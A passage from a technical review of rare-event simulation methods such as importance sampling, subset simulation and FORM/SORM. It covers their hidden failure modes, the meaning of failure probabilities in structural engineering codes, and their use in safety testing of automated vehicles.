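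With both regions, the variance grows as the event becomes rarer. The weight contains the factor e^(−tS), which is very large when the sum S of the inputs is very negative. Because of such runs, the mean square of a run's contribution grows roughly like e^(0.86m) while p shrinks like e^(−0.29m), which makes the estimator far worse than plain Monte Carlo.

Glasserman and Wang also found cases where the estimator has infinite variance, and this happens for the sum here if the thresholds move from ±1.5 to ±2. The tilt then requires t = 1, and the weight grows like e^|S| for negative S. Because the variables are exponential, the probability of such sums falls at only about the same rate, so the integral for the mean square diverges.

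Their remedy is to give explicit weight to the less likely ways of failing. In this example, the analyst makes separate runs for the two regions, each with its own tilt, and adds the two estimates. In the opening example, half a million runs centred at 4 and half a million centred at −4.2 would give the right answer with a relative error of 0.23%. Covering the second region takes little extra effort once the analyst knows that it exists.

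The harm from missing a region depends on that region's share of p, which the variance does not show. In the Glasserman-Wang sum, the lower region holds 0.8% of p when m is 10 and about two parts in a million when m is 30. Bai and colleagues found that the one-sided and two-sided estimators gave nearly the same results with 10,000 runs.

The loss was much larger when they changed their ten-step random walk so that it could fail in either direction. Each direction accounts for half of p, and a proposal aimed at only one gave about half the right answer at all six rarity levels. At the rarest, where p is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, it gave 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ with a 7% margin of error. A mixture aimed at every failure point gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ with a 12% margin. The wrong estimate had the narrower relative margin at every level, so an analyst who went by the smaller reported error would have chosen the wrong method.

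Bai and colleagues consider an error of this size acceptable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. That is reasonable when the proposal covers the largest region, but an analyst who knows of only one region can't be sure it is the largest.

### Score functions that lead the wrong way

Subset simulation would handle the opening example well, because it starts from ordinary draws and the highest-scoring tenth of them come from both sides. But the score function can lead the samples away from the main failure region, as Breitung (2017) showed with constructed examples in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*.

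One has two standard normal inputs and fails if x₁ exceeds 4 or x₂ exceeds 5. The first way of failing accounts for 99% of p, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung measures closeness to failure by the smaller of two margins, each of which reaches zero at failure:

- For x₁, the margin is 0.85 − 0.1x₁ up to 3.5, and 4 − x₁ after that.
- For x₂, it is 2.3 − x₂ up to 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ after that.

The margin for x₁ shrinks slowly at first and quickly near failure, while the margin for x₂ does the opposite. At moderate values, a large x₂ therefore looks more dangerous than it is. If each threshold keeps exactly a tenth of the probability, normal tables give the share that lies on the x₁ side:

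| Stage | Probability | Share on the x₁ side |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 10% | 49% |
| Second threshold | 1% | 0.9% |
| Third threshold | 0.1% | 7% |
| Fourth threshold | 0.01% | 50% |
| Failure | 0.0032% | 99% |

Breitung used 500 samples per level. Of the 500 that pass the first threshold, an average of only 0.5 pass the second on the x₁ side. Most runs therefore have no seed there, so their chains continue along x₂ and give an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low. The usual error formula, with γ = 3 and independent levels, would give a relative error of about 70%. If one seed lands on the x₁ side, it makes up one in 50 of the seeds when the correct share is about one in 100, so the estimate is about twice the true value.

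*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021), which uses this function as a test problem, explains that it was designed to make subset simulation fail. The same failure event would cause no difficulty with the simpler margins 4 − x₁ and 5 − x₂, so a good result with one score function is little evidence that another will work. Breitung reports an equally large underestimate in a second example, in which a logistic curve replaces one of two simple margins. That example is less convincing, because the formula as printed would lead the samples towards the larger failure region.

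Chains that do not mix are also a problem. Because their moves are small, a chain that starts in one of several separate failure regions usually stays there. The acceptance rate can still look normal.

Another of Breitung's examples has four equally probable failure regions, where the product of the two inputs is above 15 or below −15. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions only nine times, three regions 29 times, two 11 times and one once. Breitung warns that missing regions may lead to systematic underestimation, but it should not in this symmetrical case, because samples from the surviving regions replace the lost ones and have the same chance of passing the later thresholds. The estimate suffers when the lost region is the one whose samples are most likely to go on to fail, as in the first example. Even in the symmetrical case, an engineer who wanted to know how the system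 fails would usually miss at least one way.

### Do the usual safeguards catch the error?

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and falls to about 1 when a single weight dominates. For the failing runs in the opening example, it is about 180,000. It is useful for detecting the degenerate weights that arise with many inputs, but it is reliable only if the sample already includes the important failures. A single run from the lower region would reduce it to 1, but the sample contains none.

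Repeating the whole study ten times would give ten estimates close to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Repetition helps only if a single study has a fair chance of finding the main failure region. It works better on Breitung's first example, where perhaps a third of runs find that region, so ten repetitions would probably include some estimates about 200 times higher than the rest. Discarding these apparent outliers would leave only the wrong estimates.

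Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on a well-behaved example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed but their logarithms were close to normal. Confidence intervals therefore make more sense on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose the analyst uses a defensive mixture, drawing 10% of the million runs from the input distribution. On average, 1.3 of these 100,000 draws fall below −4.2. Each has a weight of 10, so it adds 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. About three times in four, at least one such draw appears and the reported relative error rises to about 25%, which fairly describes the uncertainty. The rest of the time, none appears and the result is as misleading as before. If the lower region were a hundred times less probable, the mixture would miss it about 99 times in 100.

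The analyst can also search for every dominant failure point. Bai and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the most probable failure point and draws a boundary (a flat plane when the inputs are normal) through it. The procedure sets aside everything beyond that boundary, searches the remaining region, and repeats until that region contains no failures. In the opening example, the second search would find the point −4.2.

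This proves the list is complete only if the optimiser can establish that no failures remain. An exact solver can do so for a small neural network whose failure boundary consists of flat pieces, though in the handwritten-digit test the search had not finished after a week. If the analyst can only run the simulator and see its output, they learn only that the optimiser has found no more failures. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which points are safe to leave out for a given problem and number of runs.

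### Upper bounds instead of estimates

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that general-purpose methods can badly underestimate the failure probability of a complicated simulator while the standard diagnostics look normal. Their method, Deep-PrAE, aims for an upper bound on p and has two stages:

1. Use runs from any sampling method to train a neural network that separates safe inputs from failing ones, in a way that never labels a failing input as safe.
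2. Find the dominant points of the network's failure set, which is larger than the real one, and estimate its probability by importance sampling.

The second-stage search is easier because the analyst has the network's formula. If the network fits poorly, the bound is loose but still correct, as *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) stressed when it introduced the method.

The guarantee in the first stage depends on orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, raising any of its components cannot make it safe. One safe run then proves that every input whose components are all no larger is safe too. This assumption suits a structure under several static weights, where adding weight never helps, but not an earthquake record, where a later push can cancel an earlier one. In the opening example, a safe run at 3.99 would seem to prove that −5 is safe, and the upper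 bound would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, below the true p.

Even where the property holds, it helps little when there are many inputs. With 1,500 independent inputs, a safe run with every input at its median rules out only 2^−1,500 of the input distribution. Without the property, the analyst can make the network more cautious by adjusting its decision threshold. In *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) concedes that this gives loose bounds in higher dimensions and that overestimation may be hard to guarantee, and recommends the method only when an upper bound is enough.

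Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that requires no assumption about the shape of the failure event. They draw a share δ of the N runs from the input distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/δ. They then apply a known result, the empirical Bernstein inequality. If V is the sample variance of the runs' contributions, then with probability at least 1 − β,

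p ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3δ(N − 1))

The last term allows for large weights that have not yet appeared. In the opening example, with δ = 10% and 95% confidence, this term is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. Even if no run reaches the lower region, the upper bound is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is valid but 2.6 times the true value. A million plain Monte Carlo runs with the expected 45 failures would give a tighter upper bound of about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵.

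The guarantee is valid because the inequality uses the largest possible weight. Bai and colleagues use the same inequality for one of their confidence intervals, but with the largest weight near the failure points they already know. In the opening example, that interval would extend only 0.6% on either side of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and miss p.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated car that has to brake behind another. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain Monte Carlo. This faster rate doesn't help when the event is very rare, because the bound's last term is at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence for any proposal. Showing that p is below one in a million therefore takes more than 8.6 million runs, compared with three million failure-free runs of plain Monte Carlo.

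A better inequality could narrow this gap but not close it. Suppose the proposal practically never reaches a failure region that has probability h under the input distribution. The probability that all N runs miss this region is about e^(−δNh), which is 5% when h is 3/(δN). Without assumptions about where the failures are, any 95% upper bound has to allow for a missed region of that probability. If every run comes from the input distribution, δ is 1 and this is the 3/N rule for plain Monte Carlo.

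Doing better requires an assumption about the failures. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) gives bounds for a finite number of runs that can hold even when the usual variance bound is infinite. These bounds depend on a measure of how far the proposal is from its target, which for a failure probability is the distribution of natural failures. In the opening example, an analyst who knew only the upper region would calculate a small distance, and the resulting bound would be wrong for the same reason as the estimate.

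## What do computed failure probabilities mean in structural engineering?

Structural engineers have traditionally assumed that most of the failure probability lies near the design point, which lets them estimate it from a few dozen runs without random sampling. They still compare sampling methods with these approximations, and they use the results to set the safety margins in building codes.

### Load, resistance and the reliability index

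In the simplest problem, a steel bar has a random resistance R and carries a random load S. The limit-state function g = R − S is the remaining margin, and the bar fails when g is zero or less. For the bridge, g is the threshold minus the score.

Suppose R has a mean of 400 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 30, S has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, and both are normal and independent. The margin is then normal with mean 200 and standard deviation √(30² + 40²) = 50. The bar fails if the margin falls four standard deviations below its mean, which has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The number 4 is the reliability index, β. In general, engineers define β by

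p = Φ(−β)

where Φ(z) is, as before, the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An index of 3 means a failure probability of about 1 in 740, and an index of 5 means 1 in 3.5 million.

Most problems have more inputs, and many of these are not normal. Engineers again convert them to standard normal variables and find the design point, the failure nearest the origin. The first-order reliability method, FORM, treats the failure boundary as flat at that point. The failure probability is then Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point. The second-order method, SORM, also uses the curvatures κ₁, κ₂ and so on of the boundary, which are positive where it bends away from the origin:

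p ≈ Φ(−β)/√((1 + βκ₁)(1 + βκ₂)…)

Papaioannou and colleagues used a test function whose boundary curves in only one direction. With β = 4 and a curvature of 1, the true probability is 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. SORM gives 1.42 × 10⁻⁵, while FORM gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice the true value.

They warn that both methods can be far off when there are many inputs or the boundary is strongly curved. Small curvatures can also add up to a large error. For example, if the boundary bends away from the origin in a hundred directions, each with a curvature of 0.01, FORM's estimate at β = 4 is about nine times too high and SORM's is about 25% too high.

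Both methods also miss failures that lie elsewhere. One of Helal and Elvira's test problems has four failure regions, only two of which contain a nearest point. The failure probability is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, and FORM applied at one of the nearest points gives half of that. The two more distant regions account for about 40% of the total.

### How do sampling methods compare on structures?

FORM can be very accurate when one or two inputs dominate. *A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation* (dos Santos and Beck, 2014) compares several sampling methods on a steel transmission tower with two random inputs, the wind speed and the stiffness of the steel. FORM gave a failure probability of 1.088 × 10⁻⁴, within 1% of the reference value of 1.096 × 10⁻⁴.

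The table shows their results for the tower and two simpler problems. Each range covers three ways of generating the random numbers. The first figure in each cell is the distance from the reference value, and the figure in brackets is the method's reported relative error.

| Problem | Runs | Importance sampling | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with six inputs | 2,300 | 19–30% (6–7%) | 5–61% (47–56%) |
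| Truss with six ways to fail | 3,700 | 2–5% (3%) | 4–40% (32–34%) |
| Transmission tower | 14,800 | under 1% (1%) | 1–79% (20%) |

Importance sampling did very well on the two structures. On the formula, all three of its estimates were too low by several times the reported error, and the gap remained in tests with up to a million runs. The proposal replaced each input's mean with its value at the design point. One of the inputs has a uniform distribution, so moving its mean may have prevented the proposal from sampling part of its range, violating the support condition. dos Santos and Beck considered the bias acceptable, but an engineer without a reference value would not have known about it. Subset simulation was less accurate on the structures, but its large reported errors better indicated how unreliable its estimates were.

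These problems have few inputs. In *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004) argued that methods which work well with a few inputs may become impractical with many, although some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation can handle many inputs. A benchmark proposed the same year tested this, and Schuëller and Pradlwarter (2007) summarized it in *Benchmark study on reliability estimation in higher dimensions of structural systems*. According to a 2005 conference paper with the same title, the benchmark had three problems with many random variables, covering linear and nonlinear systems with uncertain materials, loads or both.

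In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, Au, Ching and Beck tested three versions of subset simulation on three benchmark problems. The original version worked on all three, but the splitting version worked only on those with moving structures. Beck and Zuev report that, on the moving structures, a hybrid of the two was slightly more accurate than the original for the same amount of computing. In *Application of spherical subset simulation method*, another team found that its own two methods were also efficient. Because these teams tested methods they had developed, the results are better evidence that sampling can handle many inputs than that others should choose a particular method.

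### The first-passage problem

Engineers call failures like the bridge's, which can happen at any moment of the earthquake, first-passage or first-excursion problems. Beck and Zuev note that FORM and SORM do not apply to them directly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *First excursion probability of dynamical systems*, trace the older approach to a formula that Rice published in 1945 for how often a random signal crosses a given level. If the deck's displacement is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and it sways f times a second, it rises through the level b about

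f × e^(−b²/(2σ²))

times a second. Take one sway per second, thirty seconds of steady shaking and a threshold of 5σ on either side. The expected number of crossings is 2 × 30 × e^(−12.5), or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If crossings are independent, this is also very nearly the failure probability. It is almost 400 times the probability that the deck is beyond the threshold at any one instant.

Crossings are often not independent. A lightly damped structure sways with a slowly changing amplitude, so a crossing in one cycle makes another in the next cycle likely. If crossings come in groups of three on average, the failure probability is about a third of the figure above. Jiang and colleagues add that the independence assumption is unsuitable for nonlinear structures, such as a building whose frame yields.

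Sampling avoids these assumptions because each run simulates the structure through the whole earthquake. Au and Beck introduced subset simulation in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and tested it on a single oscillator and on a five-storey building that yields under uncertain shaking.

### Recent tests

Newer methods still fail on problems with many inputs. Helal and Elvira compared their mixture of proposals with two other methods on a failure event with a flat boundary and a probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. With 80 inputs, their basic method gave 2.13 × 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 6.5%. A cross-entropy method gave about twice the true value. A version of subset simulation that uses a single importance sampling proposal at each level gave 5.56 × 10⁻¹², which is too low by a factor of about 40 million. FORM solves this problem exactly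 with any number of inputs because the boundary is flat.

Their method used more than 100,000 runs here, while plain Monte Carlo would need about a million for the same accuracy. All four of their test problems are short formulas, which a computer can evaluate millions of times in almost no time. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) includes a more realistic structure, a 34-storey frame with 102 random loads and stiffnesses, and reports accurate estimates with far fewer runs than the methods it was compared with. But the loads are static, so each run takes much less computing time than an earthquake simulation. At one minute per run, 100,000 runs would take more than two months.

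### Surrogates and active learning

When each run takes this much computation, engineers often replace the simulator with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a small number of runs. The surrogate has to be accurate only near the failure boundary, because elsewhere even a rough prediction gets the sign of g right. Active learning therefore places each new run where the surrogate's prediction of failure or survival is most uncertain.

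The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which engineers call Kriging. It passes through the values of g from the completed runs and gives a prediction ĝ and a standard deviation s for every other input. A widely used method, which Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011, works as follows:

1. Draw a large set of inputs, say a million, from the input distribution without running the simulator on them.
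2. Run the simulator on a dozen or so and fit the surrogate.
3. For every input in the set, calculate |ĝ|/s, the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the failure boundary.
4. Run the simulator on the input with the smallest value, refit the surrogate and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when every value is at least 2. The estimate of p is the share of the million inputs for which ĝ is zero or less.

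Using a surrogate can reduce the work to tens or hundreds of simulator runs. It works less well for extremely rare failures, because a million ordinary inputs may not include any that cause failure. The survey and benchmark *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) concludes that surrogates should be combined with more advanced sampling methods. For example, the analyst can run subset simulation on the surrogate.

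Using a surrogate adds another error, equal to the probability of the safe inputs it classifies as failures minus the probability of the failures it classifies as safe. Drawing more inputs leaves this error unchanged, but more simulator runs can reduce it.

The stopping rule does not guarantee that the error is small compared with p. An input two standard deviations from the boundary has a 2.3% chance of being misclassified, if the surrogate's standard deviation is right. Suppose the surrogate classifies 10,000 of the million inputs as safe, and each is exactly two standard deviations from the boundary. On average, about 230 of them would be misclassified, but a true p of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to only 100 failures among the million.

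Some methods correct the estimate with importance sampling. Let π(x) = Φ(−ĝ/s) be the probability of failure that the surrogate assigns to the input x, and let p_s be the average of π under the input distribution, which is cheap to compute. The analyst draws inputs from the density π(x)f(x)/p_s, which favours likely failures, and runs the real simulator on them. The importance weight is p_s/π(x), so

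p = p_s × (average of 1/π(x) for runs that fail and 0 for runs that do not)

If p_s is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the average over 200 real runs is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The correction is unbiased when p_s is exact, but in practice it will miss any failure region that the surrogate confidently classifies as safe.

A Gaussian process needs many more runs as the number of inputs grows, so it cannot easily use the 1,500 numbers of an earthquake record as inputs. A stochastic emulator uses only a few inputs, such as the strength of the earthquake, and predicts a distribution of responses. *Stochastic Emulation using Generalized Stratified Sampling for Performance-Based Risk Optimization of Structures* (2026) uses such an emulator to choose designs by their risk.

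### Are these probabilities real?

Most engineers who design a building never calculate its failure probability. They multiply the expected loads by safety factors, divide the strengths by other factors, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. The committees that write the codes choose these factors so that typical designs reach a target reliability index. The Eurocode, the European design standard, recommends an index of 3.8 over fifty years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Its annex describes such probabilities as notional, meaning that engineers can use them to calibrate codes and compare designs but should not expect them to match actual collapse rates.

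One reason is that p depends heavily on the tails of the assumed distributions, where there are few or no measurements. The table compares three designs for the steel bar. In the last column, the load has the same mean and standard deviation as before but follows a Gumbel distribution. This distribution is a common choice for extreme winds, and dos Santos and Beck used it for their tower.

| Resistance (mean, standard deviation) | p with a normal load | p with a Gumbel load |
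|---|---|---|
| 400, 30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 420, 30 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 440, 50 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the first design, the choice of distribution changes p by a factor of 46, and twenty years of load measurements would often be too few to show which distribution is right. Comparisons between designs are less sensitive to this choice, but can still change with it. The second design has a lower p than the first under both distributions, by a factor of six under one but only two under the other. The third has the highest p of the three if the load is normal, but a lower p than the first if the load is Gumbel. Notional probabilities are therefore most reliable for comparing similar designs.

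How the inputs vary together is also uncertain. Papaioannou and colleagues note that engineers usually know only the distribution of each input and the correlations between them. The standard remedy is to assume a joint distribution that fits this information, but measurements of ordinary conditions provide little evidence about whether extreme values occur together.

The other main objection is that many real collapses have little to do with unusually high loads or weak materials. In 1981 two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. A change to the hanger rods had doubled the load on a connection that was already too weak, and nobody caught the mistake. Calculations of p normally assume that the builders follow a correct design. If one building in a thousand contained a serious undetected error that gave it a 10% chance of collapsing within fifty years,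 such errors alone would cause 10 collapses per 100,000 buildings, more than the Eurocode's target allows for all causes.

Defenders of the calculations can point out that buildings properly designed and built to the codes rarely collapse under ordinary loads. The prominence of human error among the causes of collapse also gives them some support, because if the safety factors were much too small, many buildings without such errors would collapse too. Some also interpret p as a degree of belief, given what the engineer knows, rather than as a collapse rate. Beck and Zuev describe a "robust" failure probability, which averages over the model's uncertain properties as well as the loads. This partly answers the objection about uncertain inputs, but it cannot account for a mistake that nobody thought to model.

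The codes' good record is weaker evidence for the calculated probabilities, because committees often based their targets on existing practice. When American researchers calibrated load factors around 1980, they found that accepted designs had indexes of about 3 for ordinary loads, 2.5 with wind and 1.75 with earthquakes, and they chose targets to match. An index of 1.75, taken literally, means a 4% chance of failure over fifty years, which few engineers would accept as a forecast. The method still works, because a committee that uses the same assumptions to analyse old designs and set new factors will largely reproduce the old safety margins, even if every calculated probability is ten times too high.

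The factors therefore depend on the models used to calibrate them. Simple design formulas often underestimate a structure's strength, which leaves a hidden reserve of strength. An engineer who switches to a more accurate simulator but keeps the old factors may use up that reserve and design a less safe structure. A new type of structure has no record of accepted designs to calibrate against, so the engineer has to rely much more on the calculated probability.

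## What have these methods shown about automated vehicles?

Test driving alone would take too long to show that automated vehicles are safe, so developers rely heavily on simulation. They can use it to find any crash, find the most likely crash, or estimate the probability of a crash.

### Three different tasks

*Deep importance sampling* studies often use short highway scenarios. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), one car cuts in ahead of the automated car while another follows close behind. Suppose x₁ measures how closely the cutting-in car cuts in and x₂ measures how hard it then brakes, that both are standard normal, and that the automated car crashes if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 5.66.

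Falsification looks for any input that causes a crash. A search that keeps raising both inputs might return the point (5, 5). The simulated car crashes there, but the probability density is 24 million times lower than at the most likely crash, (2.83, 2.83).

Adaptive stress testing looks for that most likely crash using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a reward. The program chooses the disturbances at each step of a run, such as another car's braking. Its reward is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, minus a large penalty if the run ends without a crash. Because that sum is the log-probability of the whole sequence, the crashing run with the highest reward is the most probable one. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) object in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that such methods need an explicit model of the system's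 states and transitions, which may not match the real software. Some versions avoid needing such a model by controlling only the simulator's random seeds.

The third task is to estimate the crash probability, here 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. If an engineer changes the software so that the car crashes only when x₁ and x₂ are both above 2.83, the probability falls to 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, about one-sixth of its earlier value. Both searches could still return the same answers as before, because (2.83, 2.83) is still the most likely crash and (5, 5) is still a crash.

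How quickly a search finds a crash depends mostly on the search method. A crash is nearly always possible on open roads, because another driver can force one. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues write in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that it is trivial to show that failures exist. Finding no crash is also weak evidence, because the search may have got stuck in a harmless region.

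### A simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated crash risk for two neural-network drivers, one relying mainly on a laser rangefinder and the other also using a camera. Each drove among five other cars on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. To model the other drivers, they trained several networks to imitate people in traffic videos from that road. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 parameters in the networks' last layer, so that driving style could vary slightly between runs. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds by hand.

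The cross-entropy method learned a proposal in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. Sampling from this proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain Monte Carlo. That comparison excludes the runs needed to learn the proposal, which for the laser-guided driver were 100 rounds of 5,000. Another 100,000 runs gave an estimated probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the rarest event, with a relative error of 45%. Plain Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a relative error of about 37%.

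The camera-guided driver, whose simulations ran about 15 times slower, gave a better result. Fitting the proposal took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 more gave a probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 31%. At that probability, 70,000 plain runs would give a relative error of about 49%. However, the estimates at all four danger thresholds were between a third and just over a half lower than those from plain simulation. The thresholds share the same runs and the largest gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so the differences could be due to chance. A proposal that missed some of the failures would also produce low estimates.

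Each run's score was its shortest time to collision, which is how soon two cars would meet if neither changed speed or direction. O'Kelly and colleagues measured it from the tested car's centre and ended the run at contact. Sideswipes therefore scored as more dangerous than front or rear collisions. For example, if the front bumper is 2.3 metres ahead of the centre, a front collision at a closing speed of 10 metres per second scores 0.23 seconds. The rarest event required a score of 0.14 seconds or less, so it would not include this crash.

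### The openpilot test

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha next tested Openpilot, a Comma AI product that steers a car and controls its speed on highways while a human supervises. At the time, it had driven more than 10 million miles in over 4,500 cars. The researchers connected its software to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and used the same model of other drivers as before. Each run had 426 random inputs, including the weather and starting conditions.

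They first used adaptive splitting with Markov chain moves, which is close to subset simulation, starting from 450 samples. They then trained a normalising flow on the failures and used it as an importance sampling proposal. Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten compared with plain Monte Carlo. The flow reduced it by a factor of about a hundred, even when plain Monte Carlo was given as many runs as both stages combined. For events more common than about one in a thousand, plain Monte Carlo did better than splitting.

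Norden and colleagues counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which includes some near misses. About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run covers roughly 200 metres, so this is about one failure every 1,250 miles. At this rate, 10 million miles would have produced about 8,000 failures, yet the researchers knew of few publicly discussed incidents.

Some of the difference arises because the simulated car had no radar and no human to take over, whereas most real openpilot cars had both. The weather was also invented, using published formulas under which it rains in about 42% of the runs and the sun is equally likely to be at any height from the horizon to directly overhead. The failures clustered in heavy rain and direct sunlight, so a more realistic mix of weather could change the failure rate considerably. It could also change the finding that a typical rain failure was twice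 as likely as a typical sunlight failure.

In one crash during the test, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software used the average of the possible positions, which had shifted forward, and accelerated into the car. Testing either part separately would not have revealed this fault, which does not depend on how often the sun is low.

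### Neural bridge sampling

Subset simulation discards every run below a threshold. In 2020 Sinha and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty. If a run falls short of failure by a distance d, they multiply its density by e^(−βd) and raise β in stages. At β = 0 this is the input distribution, and as β grows it approaches the distribution of natural failures. Let hₖ be the density at stage k before rescaling, and Zₖ its integral. Samples from two neighbouring stages give

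Zₖ/Zₖ₋₁ = (average of √(hₖ/hₖ₋₁) at stage k − 1) / (average of √(hₖ₋₁/hₖ) at stage k)

The failure probability p is the product of these ratios, with a correction at the last stage for runs that still do not fail. Each Markov chain move uses the gradient of the score, and normalising flows reshape the space so that neighbouring stages overlap more.

For their driving test, Sinha and colleagues compared two learned drivers in CarRacing, a simple racing game that generates tracks from 24 random numbers. The drivers had nearly equal average scores, 903 and 899. Failure meant scoring 150 or less, and the driver with the higher average failed more often, with a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other. For the same number of runs, bridge sampling had five to eight times less variance than plain Monte Carlo, while adaptive splitting was barely better than plain Monte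 Carlo.

They also tested a controller for a toy car climbing a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller would succeed from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. With a tiny random starting speed, it failed with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The failure region had a very irregular shape, and on this problem adaptive splitting had more than twice the mean squared error of plain Monte Carlo.

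### Changing only a few manoeuvres

A long drive contains thousands of decisions by other drivers, and altering all of them would make the importance weights degenerate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, altered only about 1.6% of the manoeuvres near the tested car. At each dangerous moment, they picked the car that posed the greatest threat and made its risky manoeuvres more likely. Every other manoeuvre kept its natural probability, so it contributed a factor of 1 to the weight. Their method needed about 500 times fewer runs than plain simulation for one simulated driver and 6,000 times fewer for another.

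The natural probabilities came from recordings of people driving on Michigan highways in daylight and dry weather. For each traffic situation, the researchers counted how often people changed lanes or chose each of 31 levels of acceleration. A manoeuvre that nobody made in that situation has probability zero, so no sampling method can find the crashes it would cause. The recordings contained about 14,000 lane changes, which is not many when spread over every combination of speeds and distances.

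In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when another car should do something dangerous. They removed more than 99% of the time steps from the training data because most moments of a drive carry no information about crashes.

They used this training for two of the three tasks. For falsification, the program controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for each crash, and it learned to surround the tested car. For estimation, the reward for each crash was minus the product of two importance weights, one under the proposal being trained and one under the proposal that generated the run. The average reward is minus the mean square of a run's contribution to the estimate, so maximising it minimises the estimator's variance. When the researchers generated the training runs from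 the proposal being trained, crashes became more frequent but the estimated crash rate was too low. They avoided this by generating the runs from a fixed proposal.

The table gives the number of tests needed for a margin of error of 30%:

| Setting | Plain simulation | Learned proposal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
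| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These counts leave out training, but one trained proposal can be used to test several vehicles. On the two-lane highway, the same proposal worked for a second driving system without retraining, again with about 1,000 times fewer tests.

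In the last two rows, a real Lincoln running the open-source software Autoware drove on empty tracks in Michigan while a simulator added virtual cars to the software's input. These rows have the largest ratios and the least evidence behind them. For the simulated highway, Feng and colleagues also made 234 million plain runs, and the crash rate and mix of crash types matched the importance sampling results. Nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests, so the track estimates have no similar check for crash types that the proposal missed.

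### Newer methods

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025), Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on 500,000 simulated runs of a racing car drifting around a corner. A cross-entropy proposal fitted to the flow's standard normal inputs gave an estimated failure probability 4% below the reference value of 0.0062, while a proposal fitted directly to the simulator's outcomes gave an estimate 96% below it.

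This is a clear improvement in finding failures, but it saved no simulation. The training runs alone would contain about 3,100 failures, and simply counting them would give a relative error of 1.8%. The flow could estimate the probability of rarer failures, but only if it were accurate where it had seen little or no data. In a test with a simulated fighter jet, the estimates were 61% too low and varied by only about 0.1 percentage points across 20 repetitions.

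All the road-driving studies depend on a hand-made measure of danger, such as time to collision. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the score function from examples. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score measures how close the embedding is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then proceeds as usual. Neither of the paper's two tests involved driving. In the first, on misread handwritten digits, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a hand-made score. The second was on attempts to make language models break their safety rules.

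The region A that the score picks out may differ from the real failure event T. Wang and colleagues correct for this with labelled examples:

P(T) = P(A) × precision/recall

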